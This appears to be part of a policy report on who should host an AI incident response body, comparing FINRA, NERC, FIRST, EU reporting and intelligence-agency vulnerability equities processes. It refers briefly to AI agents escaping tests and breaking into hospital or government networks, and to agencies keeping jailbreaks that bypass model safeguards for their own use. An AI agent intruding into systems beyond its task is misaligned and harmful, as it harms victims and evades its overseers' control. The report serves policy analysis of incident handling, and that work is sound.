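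FINRA's member firms elect seven of its governors, with seats reserved for small, medium and large firms. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that this majority may not be enough because of "composition drift", in which the public governors' conflicts of interest gradually turn the board away from public priorities. An AI body could be especially vulnerable, because many independent experts have worked for a developer, advise one or own shares in one.

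The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It reviews FINRA's rules, can change them itself, inspects FINRA's work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. It also reviews changes to FINRA's fees but, unlike FERC, doesn't approve an annual budget.

FINRA keeps the fines it collects, which could tempt it to impose more of them. Its policy therefore forbids it to rely on fines when setting its budget or to link them to employees' pay. The board has to approve how FINRA spends the money, for example on technology or investor education, and FINRA publishes an annual account. NERC has a simpler approach, but it returns the money from fines to the industry that broke the rules. An AI body could instead put fines into a fund for victims, who would otherwise have to seek compensation from the developer themselves.

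FINRA's best-known failure shows that a second overseer may repeat the first one's mistake. Bernard Madoff, who had served on the board of FINRA's predecessor, ran a huge fraud until 2008 without either FINRA or the SEC stopping him. FINRA argued that the fraud took place in his investment advice business, outside its jurisdiction, but a committee of its board found that examiners had overlooked facts that deserved inquiry. The case doesn't prove that Madoff's connections protected him, since the SEC missed the fraud too.

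### *Alpine* and the limits on private power

A private body can exercise government power in the US only if a government agency keeps control of it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a Utah brokerage challenged FINRA's use of a fast-track proceeding to expel it. FINRA had accused the firm of misusing customers' money, and then of violating an order to stop. FINRA's rules allowed the expulsion to take effect before the SEC reviewed it.

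In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that it was probably unconstitutional for FINRA to expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business, so a later victory at the SEC might have come too late to save it. The court barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed, but let the hearing go ahead. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether FINRA could impose lesser penalties before review. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

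Later that month, the Supreme Court was more relaxed about private bodies in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. A private company helps to run a telephone subsidy fund for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), partly by estimating how much telecoms firms should pay. By six votes to three, the court upheld the arrangement because the company advises and the FCC makes the decisions. The FCC can approve the figures by not objecting for 14 days. The court then told three appeals courts, which had disagreed about the enforcement powers of a private horse-racing authority, to reconsider their rulings.

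Under these cases, a private AI incident response body could still receive voluntary reports, analyse logs and warn victims, because these tasks involve little or no government power. A compulsory levy or reporting rule would probably also be lawful if an agency approved it, as at NERC. But if the body could issue an emergency order forcing a developer to shut down a widely used model, the developer would have a strong claim under *Alpine*, since a few days offline could do lasting harm before any review. An agency official would need to be on call at all hours to make that decision.

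### The AI proposals of 2026

Hassabis published his plan for a US-led standards body on 14 July 2026. Independent technical experts would sit on its board. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the body would be able to slow the industry down if necessary.

Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was already reviewing it, according to the version of the report republished by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Developers wanted predictable rules after the June takedown of Anthropic's models, and banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. The plan would have given both industries a larger role in setting standards. It did not settle who would pay or what the SEC would do.

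The White House drafted an executive order to create a public–private regulator, but the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

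OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and that the companies based it on FINRA. Yet they now plan to launch it without government oversight. That would make SAFA an industry association with an ambitious rulebook, because no agency could reject its rules and no law would require developers to join.

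On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the voluntary accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan under which companies monitor their models, submit to outside assessments and have an independent board committee review reports on their controls. The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

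| Proposal | Main work | Government's role | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Test models for up to 30 days before release | Federal oversight, with testing eventually a condition of release in the US | Inspired SAFA |
| Plan linked to Bessent | Vet models' safety | Supervision by the SEC | No regulator created |
| SAFA | Set rules for testing and incident reports, and certify auditors | None planned | Launch planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
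| White House accord | Internal controls, audits and board reviews | Encouragement without enforcement | Companies due to hire auditors by 31 December |

SAFA is the most relevant of these to incident response because it would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. However, writing reporting rules is much easier than running a response desk around the clock, and the companies have not said who would receive the reports. They also have not settled whether SAFA would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISSI.

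SAFA's possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISSI, according to 李. The working group had not approached everyone on its list. Both candidates know the subject well, but either appointment would link SAFA to an organisation whose work SAFA might have to judge.

The Super Intelligence Force could still revive the supervised version. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, says the task force's chair, Jay Clayton, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton used to chair the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), so he has supervised FINRA. But his permission couldn't make membership compulsory. That would require a law like the ones Congress passed to give NERC and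 FINRA their authority.

The companies are due to choose their auditors before SAFA can certify any. If SAFA later finds one of those auditors isn't good enough, it will have to tell a founder or potential member that its first audit was inadequate.

### Does the comparison with power and finance hold?

FINRA can expel a broker without harming the rest of the market, because customers have thousands of others to choose from. An AI body might oversee only six developers, and excluding one could cut off millions of users and several government departments, so a threat of expulsion would be hard to believe. Any three of the six could also block a reporting requirement under a simple version of NERC's two-thirds rule, with one vote per developer.

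The nuclear industry is a partial counterexample. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a few dozen US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Its ratings affect their insurance premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already shut down the Peach Bottom plant, where operators had slept on duty, when the institute's criticism of the plant helped force out the utility's chief executive in 1988. So a small group can police itself, at least when a strong regulator backs it. Nuclear utilities also mostly served separate regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers and could use an investigation to hurt a rival.

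A self-regulatory body could also put companies outside the founding group at a competitive disadvantage. The Straits Times reported that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. According to 李, Meta and many open-weight developers would probably escape SAFA's first assessments but could later face standards they had not helped to write. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework* (Steele, 2026), an essay for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, similarly warns against rules that favour a few incumbents and their investors. Steele accepts that a self-regulatory body could do part of the work, but not replace public regulation. An incident response body would pose less of this danger if it took reports about every developer and charged small ones little or nothing.

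The lack of settled standards is a bigger obstacle to certifying models than to handling incidents. NERC had decades of engineering practice to draw on when its rules became binding. The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former AI officials from the NSA and NIST, argues that AI has no settled science of assessment. Models quickly outgrow tests, and a certificate can become outdated when a system changes. But a response body can warn a hospital that an agent has entered its network without first deciding whether the model is safe. It can start with simple rules on what to report and how quickly, and revise them as cases accumulate.

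The same article proposes that neutral funders, not developers, pay the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies pay for shared testing equipment. A response body could likewise spend the industry levy on its computers and night staff, and use public money to pay the people who set severity grades. This would protect the decisions that developers most want to influence, but the people who set the grades would then depend on the government's budget.

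Finding a competent supervisor would be harder. FERC already knew the power industry when it took charge of NERC, and the SEC had existed for four years when Congress authorised the brokers' association that became FINRA. The SEC has long experience of supervising a private regulator but little of AI agents. CAISI knows more about AI agents but has little experience of supervision and a tiny budget. A weak supervisor would probably accept the body's technical judgements, leaving the developers' influence largely unchecked.

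The supervisor's independence also matters. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator controlled by the White House. His concern also applies to a private body if the agency supervising it takes instructions from the president. A minister's request to delay a report would then reach the body as part of ordinary supervision.

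Secrecy would complicate supervision further. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that FINRA's examinations have never produced information that was itself a national security asset, but that an AI body's findings soon would be. The body's access to several developers' unreleased models would also attract foreign spies. If the government classified too many of its findings, the body could become an extension of the intelligence agencies without the legal safeguards that apply to those agencies.

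Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, is more optimistic and considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions open. Starting with voluntary commitments lets developers test reporting forms and audits before Congress fixes them in law. But NERC had 35 years of voluntary rules before the 2003 blackout, and its members still broke them when compliance, such as trimming trees and watching alarms, cost money.

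## An international network or organisation as host

Each host considered so far would be based in a single country, but AI incidents often involve two or more. When an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, the transcripts were in the US and the victim was in Australia. An international body could connect the two sides so that neither had to work out whom to call.

### The case for an international body

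A handful of companies in the US and China build most of the leading models, but people use them almost everywhere. A government elsewhere usually can't order those companies to hand over logs, and the developer's own government may not treat a break-in abroad as urgent. Anyone in the world may also be running a copy of an open-weight model, so a warning about one has to reach users in every country.

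No single government has everyone's trust either. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from UK AISI, which showed that even a close ally can lose access. A French hospital might not want to send its records to the NSA, and a Chinese developer would be even more reluctant.

Small countries with no leading developer have an especially strong interest in shared reports. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses across borders, because safety information now comes largely from developers. The pilot would start with common incident categories and secure reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway said talks between experts would follow but set no timetable.

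Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has also talked to his counterparts in the G7 group of rich democracies about creating an AI safety organisation, according to CP24's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The group's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and their chair's statement named a high-level expert group as an option, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). An expert group could agree on definitions, but it wouldn't be on call to respond to incidents.

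### FIRST, a global association under US law

Computer security already has a global association of response teams, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). CERT/CC and other early teams founded it in 1990, after they had coordinated badly in response to a worm that spread through NASA's network in 1989. It now has more than 700 member teams from governments, companies and universities in over 100 countries. FIRST is a US nonprofit with its office in North Carolina.

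A team that wants to join FIRST needs two existing members to sponsor it, and a sponsor checks how the applicant works. This vetting lets a team in Brazil send sensitive details to one in Japan that it has never met. Members pay a few thousand dollars a year. If 700 teams paid $2,500 each, FIRST would collect $1.75 million, less than half the cost of the 15-person incident desk described earlier. FIRST also earns money from its conferences.

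FIRST maintains the Traffic Light Protocol, the colour labels FS-ISAC uses for banks. In 2022 FIRST added a stricter form of amber, which bars recipients from sharing information outside their own organisation, even with clients. The labels depend on trust and are not legally binding, but a member that ignores them may stop receiving reports.

FIRST gives its members contacts, training and common standards, but leaves incident response to them. AI developers could use it immediately as a directory. After the Medicare breach, for example, OpenAI could have used it to find an Australian response team.

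Two rounds of suspensions show the limits of FIRST's neutrality. In September 2019 it suspended the Chinese telecoms company Huawei after lawyers advised it on changes to US export rules, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. FIRST's director, Chris Gibson, said everyone should work to limit the effect of sanctions and export rules on incident responders. TechNode (2019) pointed out that the suspension could put many Huawei users at risk, because members share intelligence about threats.

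In March 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members. Kaspersky ICS CERT (2022), the industrial security team of a Russian antivirus company, said the decision called into question "the fundamental principle of trust". According to CovertAction Magazine, which is hostile to US foreign policy and portrays FIRST as a tool of the US government, the suspended teams included the Russian central bank's. There is good evidence that US law drove the Huawei decision. It is less clear how far the law required FIRST to suspend every team from two countries and how far its board chose to.

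Suspension can be partial. RIPE NCC, the Dutch association that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, freezes the membership of organisations under EU sanctions. They can't request new addresses but keep the ones they have, according to RIPE NCC's *Latest EU Sanctions / 2022 Invoices*. If its lawyers obtained permission in advance, an AI incident response body could similarly stop a sanctioned developer from voting or attending meetings but still accept its reports and send it urgent warnings.

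Moving to a neutral country would help only a little. The foundation behind RISC-V, an open design for computer chips, moved from the US to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions. But Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022, and US export rules can apply to American technology abroad. A treaty organisation would have better protection, since its host country normally grants it immunity from local courts. The companies that report to it would still have to obey their own governments.

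### The network of AI institutes

Ten governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Each took part through its AI safety institute or an office that did similar work.

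The members' first joint tests checked whether institutes in different countries could get comparable results from the same model. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. A later exercise, in 2025, tested agents for data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity risks.

In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that the new name reflected a "re-focus" on developing tests. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the UK became coordinator at the same time, after a meeting in San Diego.

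The network has not announced any role in handling incidents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the network completed its first guide to good practice, written mainly for outside evaluators, at its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, and planned to work next on testing AI agents. Canada's institute argued in an accompanying post that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. A response body would need a similar rule for its warnings.

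The institutes could still be useful after an incident, because they know one another and have practised running the same test in several countries. If an agent misbehaved in Japanese, Japan's institute could try to reproduce the failure while UK AISI tried in English. But the institutes would need access to the model, and most have less access than UK AISI.

### The EU's reporting platform

The EU has a working system for sending security reports across borders. Its 2016 cybersecurity directive created the CSIRTs Network, a network of national response teams. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides the secretariat. The teams now share a reporting platform under the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. The platform opened on 11 September 2026, when manufacturers' duty to report began.

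Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect their products' security. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the deadlines. After learning of the problem, a manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report on a flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, and the final report on an incident is due a month after the fuller notification.

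The manufacturer files one report, to the national team in the country where it mainly takes decisions about its products' security. If it has no base in the EU, it files in the country where its authorised representative covers the most products or, failing that, in the country of its main importer, then of its main distributor, and finally in the country with the most users. The platform normally shows the report to ENISA at the same time, and the receiving team passes it to the other countries where the product is available.

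The receiving team can delay a report or withhold it from other countries in "particularly exceptional circumstances", and the manufacturer may ask it to. If the manufacturer marks its notification as such a case, ENISA at first gets only part of it. This exception makes sense because details of an unrepaired flaw become more dangerous as more people see them, but it also lets the national team protect a large local employer. Critics have long accused Ireland's data protection regulator of going easy on the American technology companies based there, and the same companies might now send their security reports to Ireland.

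The law fits AI incidents less well than the platform does. An "actively exploited" flaw is one that a malicious actor has used, and it is unclear whether an agent that nobody told to attack counts as a malicious actor. To count as severe, an incident must affect the security of the manufacturer's own product, but that product may be working normally while its agent is inside a hospital's network. ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports from anyone later, including reports of near misses, and voluntary reporting would suit AI much better.

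It is too early to judge how well the platform works. Staff have to type each report by hand, in English. If the platform goes down, manufacturers are supposed to wait and file when it returns, but they can contact the national team directly in the meantime. Fines for failing to report appear to start only in December 2027, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication. ENISA's first report on trends is due by September 2028.

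### One report, three designs

Suppose a developer in San Francisco discovers on a Friday evening that its AI agent has broken into the computer systems of a hospital in Lyon. The agent created a password that still works.

A central secretariat would have its own analysts on duty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a centre like this for nuclear accidents. Governments agreed a treaty on early notification within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, and both the US and the Soviet Union signed it. In the AI version, the developer would send its logs to the secretariat, whose staff would call the hospital and the French national response team that night. They would also grade the incident on the same scale they use for every country.

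The US government could stop the report before it left California, for example by telling the developer that export controls covered the logs. Under the IAEA treaty, governments report, not power companies. If an AI treaty copied this, the developer would have to tell the US government first, and the secretariat might hear nothing until US officials had approved a summary. The secretariat's largest funders could also press it to keep quiet.

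In a federation, each country would have a contact point, and the developer would report to the American one. Its duty officer would call the French contact point, which would call the hospital. French officials would know whom to contact in Lyon and would speak the language. But the American contact point could classify the report, and the French one could hold it back to avoid embarrassing a public hospital.

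The EU's version of a federation avoids the first of these dangers. If the same reporting rules covered AI incidents, a developer whose main European base was in Dublin would report directly to Ireland's team, which would alert France. Washington could still pressure the developer, but the report would no longer have to pass through Washington. Ireland could delay the report by invoking the exception, so an AI version should set a short limit on any delay and never let the exception delay a warning to the victim.

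The last design gives the job to one institute that serves the rest. If UK AISI did it, the developer would report to London. Analysts there could repeat the agent's steps over the weekend and would send their findings to France. This would probably produce the best technical analysis, and the other countries wouldn't need to find scarce specialists.

Having the British institute lead would also give two governments a way to block the report. British ministers could tell the institute to withhold it, and the White House could again ask the developer not to share the model. If CAISI led instead, no foreign institute would need access to American models, but the French would find its reports harder to trust because it has a mandate to protect US companies from foreign rules.

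A federation looks like the best starting point, because most countries already have a national cyber team that can take an urgent call. On the earlier assumptions, staffing a new contact point around the clock in each of ten countries would take 50 people and cost about $12.5 million a year. A small secretariat could keep the directory and the common form, and the testing institutes could help with analysis. Whatever the design, the developer should also call the hospital directly, because no official needs to approve a request to change a password.

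### Which channels reach China

Chinese developers make many of the best open-weight models, so a network without them would miss incidents and leave some users without warnings. The existing channels differ widely in whom they can include.

| Channel | Chinese government bodies | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST | The national response team, CNCERT, joined in 2002 | Can join unless US law prevents it; Alibaba was a member in 2019 |
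| Network of AI institutes | Not members | Membership is for governments |
| EU reporting platform | Outside the network of national teams | Must report on covered products they sell in the EU |
| Frontier Model Forum | Membership is for companies | None among the six members |
| US–China incident channel | A direct party | No direct access announced |

FIRST has the widest reach, but the Huawei case could easily happen again. In January 2025 the US put Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, on the export blacklist that already included Huawei. US export rules generally don't restrict information that anyone can read, so a public warning could still reach Zhipu when a confidential one might not. This is a good reason for an AI incident response body to publish its warnings quickly.

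Chinese law also restricts sharing. Since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A researcher in Beijing could therefore tell an American company about a flaw in its software but couldn't tell CERT/CC, which would warn other companies with the same flaw. Foreign developers may also hesitate to tell a Chinese company about a flaw if they expect the ministry to learn of it.

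At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to set up a new direct channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which use almost the same words, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the channel would carry direct alerts about serious incidents.

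EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents each would report or how the other should respond to an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack. An American agent that escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network might look like the work of US Cyber Command.

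Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that President Xi Jinping told President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). There is still no public sign that the incident channel is running.

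Even when it opens, the channel will suit only the most serious cases. Two governments that compete over AI will not want to use it for every stray agent, and it does nothing for a victim in Kenya or Brazil. CNCERT and other national teams could handle routine cases through FIRST with less political risk, as long as US law allows FIRST to keep its Chinese members.

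## Whether a security agency would fix a weakness or exploit it

A report about an escaped AI agent may reveal a hole in widely used software that nobody else knows about. A university or civilian institute would normally tell the software's maker. A signals intelligence agency such as the NSA or GCHQ breaks into foreign systems, so it could keep the hole secret and use it. Everyone else running the software, including hospitals and companies in the agency's own country, would then remain exposed.

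The agencies argue that some secrets are worth this risk. *The Equities Process*, by Britain's surveillance watchdog IPCO, notes that a software flaw can help intelligence officers prevent a terrorist attack or identify people who sexually exploit children. Critics reply that an agency can't judge this fairly, because it gets the intelligence while other people bear most of the risk. Both governments have written procedures for making the choice.

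### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The White House published the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked secret NSA attack tools. Under this charter, the government discloses a newly discovered flaw unless it has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision whether to disclose.

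Ten departments and agencies sit on the Equities Review Board: the Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce Departments, the White House budget office, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The intelligence agencies therefore don't have a majority. But the NSA, which sits with the Defense Department, is the board's secretariat. It circulates the submissions, keeps the records and prepares the annual report, so other members depend on it for much of what they know about the process.

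A decision goes through these steps:

1. An agency that learns of an unpublished flaw submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with a stake have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, they have seven business days to reach a compromise before the case goes to the board.
4. The board looks for consensus and votes if it can't find one. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
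5. If the government discloses the flaw, it aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If it keeps the flaw, the board looks at the case again every year.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work and military operations. It also considers relations with companies and foreign governments.

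The exceptions are broad. An agreement with a foreign or private partner, such as a non-disclosure agreement, can limit what the government may reveal, and the annex with the details is classified. In 2016, under an earlier version of the process, the FBI did not submit for review the method it had bought to open a San Bernardino gunman's iPhone, saying it had not bought the rights to the technical details. A developer that insisted on a confidentiality agreement before explaining an incident could accidentally create a similar obstacle to disclosure.

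Another exception would help an incident response body. Flaws that researchers or incident responders find and intend to disclose quickly don't have to go through the board. But if the body sat inside the NSA, the NSA's leaders could decide whether it intended to disclose them.

### GCHQ's version

In November 2018, GCHQ published its process for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, first try to agree on what to do. Harder cases go to GCHQ's Equity Board and then to a committee that the NCSC's chief executive chairs. Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret* that the default was to disclose unless there was an overriding intelligence case for secrecy or disclosure might leave users less secure. GCHQ reviews the flaws it keeps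 at least once a year. The process exempts flaws that an ally has already assessed and shared, and flaws in products whose makers no longer support them.

Britain involves fewer civilian departments than the US in deciding whether to disclose a vulnerability. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, complained in its response, *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, that almost all the decision-makers came from the intelligence agencies. The Equity Board can include other departments, but GCHQ did not name them.

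Britain does have an outside overseer, IPCO, for its equities process, which decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes IPCO's role as checking how the process works in practice. According to SecurityWeek, the NCSC also doesn't put flaws that outsiders report to it through the process. This could partly reassure an AI developer, although GCHQ might already have found the same flaw and kept it.

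### How secrets get out

The NSA reportedly used its EternalBlue tool, which exploited a flaw in Windows, for more than five years. After learning that someone had stolen its tools, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April. In May, attackers used it in WannaCry, a self-spreading program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The US and British governments later linked the attackers to North Korea. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service an estimated £92 million, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

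An earlier warning from the NSA would have given victims years instead of weeks to install Microsoft's fix, though the agency's defenders can point out that the fix was available two months before the attack and many victims had not installed it. The equities process does not prevent theft, so the board would have to allow for that risk in every decision to keep a flaw secret.

Agencies have also chosen to disclose flaws. In 2019 the NCSC told Microsoft about a serious Windows flaw, later called BlueKeep. Lawfare cited this disclosure as a chance for Americans to learn from the British process. In January 2020 the NSA publicly took credit for reporting another Windows flaw.

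The official US figures show little about how typical these cases are. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* counts 39 flaws that the government disclosed in fiscal year 2023. Ten were cases from earlier years that officials had reconsidered, which suggests that the repeat reviews sometimes work. The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the government kept, so the share it disclosed could be about 90% if it kept four that year, or 28% if it kept 100. The appendix lists the number that makers had fixed as "unknown". Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that the law requires public figures going back to 2018, but that this was the only year released. No later count appears to be public.

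China offers more direct evidence of what can happen when an intelligence service controls publication. Its Ministry of State Security runs one of the country's public databases of software flaws. In 2017 Recorded Future, an American security company, found that the database published the most dangerous flaws much later than less serious ones, and inferred that the ministry was first checking whether it could use them. The following year the company found that the database's operators had changed the publication dates of at least 267 entries, hiding the delays. Outsiders could discover the delays only because the original dates had been public. The case doesn't show that the NSA or the NCSC would do the same.

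### How often somebody else finds the same flaw

Two 2017 studies reached very different estimates of how often different people find the same software flaw within a year. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, used a private research group's data on more than 200 secret flaws and the tools for exploiting them. It estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a typical stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android and other software, and estimated that at least two people independently discover 15–20% of flaws within a year.

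If the yearly chance that somebody else rediscovers a flaw is *r* and stays constant, the chance for a flaw kept for three years is 1 − (1 − *r*)³. That is about 16% at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, and about 39% at 15% a year, the lower rate from Herr and his colleagues.

The gap partly reflects what each team counted. The flaws RAND studied had already proved useful to skilled attackers, and may have been harder to find than average. Its method also missed anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, so the true rate of rediscovery was probably higher. Herr and his colleagues relied mainly on reports to software makers, which include many flaws that an intelligence agency would not keep, so their rate may be too high for a carefully chosen stockpile.

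Both estimates also predate AI models that can search software for flaws. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* describes American models as the best at this and Chinese models as only months behind. When several countries can run similar models on the same code, they will probably find more of the same flaws. An agency that still used RAND's rate in 2026 would probably underestimate the danger of keeping a flaw secret.

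### Weaknesses in the models themselves

An agency might also want to leave a weakness in an AI model unfixed. A reliable way past the model's safeguards could let officers use abilities that the developer blocks, or interfere with an agent that a hostile group is running. If a model were much better at attacking networks than its developer realised, the agency might prefer that the developer not restrict it.

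The NSA could learn of such abilities early. According to the America First Policy Institute, an executive order of June 2026 lets government agencies test powerful models, if the developers agree, for up to 30 days before the developers plan to share them with other trusted partners. The Next Web relayed a report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to adapt Mythos, possibly for attacks on foreign networks. If the report is accurate, the agency has an operational interest in models as well as a defensive one.

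Neither equities process was designed for these cases:

| Finding | US process | British process |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown hole in the software around a model | Covered | Covered |
| A reliable way past a model's safeguards | Unclear | Unclear |
| An unreported offensive skill | Apparently not covered | Apparently not covered |
| New flaws that officials find in other software by using a model | Each flaw is covered | Each flaw is covered |

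The American charter defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include a weakness in a model's safeguards, but it excludes some misuse of a product's normal features. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion covers persuading a chatbot to answer a forbidden question. GCHQ's process applies to vulnerabilities in "technology", which could include a model, but it exempts products that are insecure by design. A model's offensive skill is harder to fit under either policy, because the model may be working as its developer intended.

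A company running its own model can sometimes block a newly reported method for every user within days, whereas Windows users had to install Microsoft's fix themselves. Disclosure therefore protects people faster, but the agency also loses its secret sooner. Open-weight models can't be fixed as quickly, so officials could more plausibly argue for briefly delaying disclosure.

In the June 2026 takedown of Anthropic's models, the US government did not keep a weakness for its own use. Emil Michael said the government put Anthropic under export controls within two hours of the company's refusal to pull back a jailbroken model (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic said other companies' models offered the same level of capability. According to Security Affairs, the government's letter gave no specific national security reason, so Anthropic had to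 work out the problem from conversations and only later reviewed what it believed was the underlying report. Secrecy can slow down the people who have to fix a weakness, even when officials want it fixed.

CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank, proposes a central place to receive jailbreak reports and assess their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to the companies. CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to meet monthly with developers to discuss how well defences are keeping up. The NSA could contribute a lot to these meetings, but it would also learn which weaknesses developers can't yet fix, so a rule on what it may do with that knowledge would need to be in place first.

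### The Pentagon as Anthropic's customer and accuser

The Pentagon has another conflict of interest, because it buys models from the companies whose incident reports it would receive. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, or to invoke a law that could compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*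 (2026).

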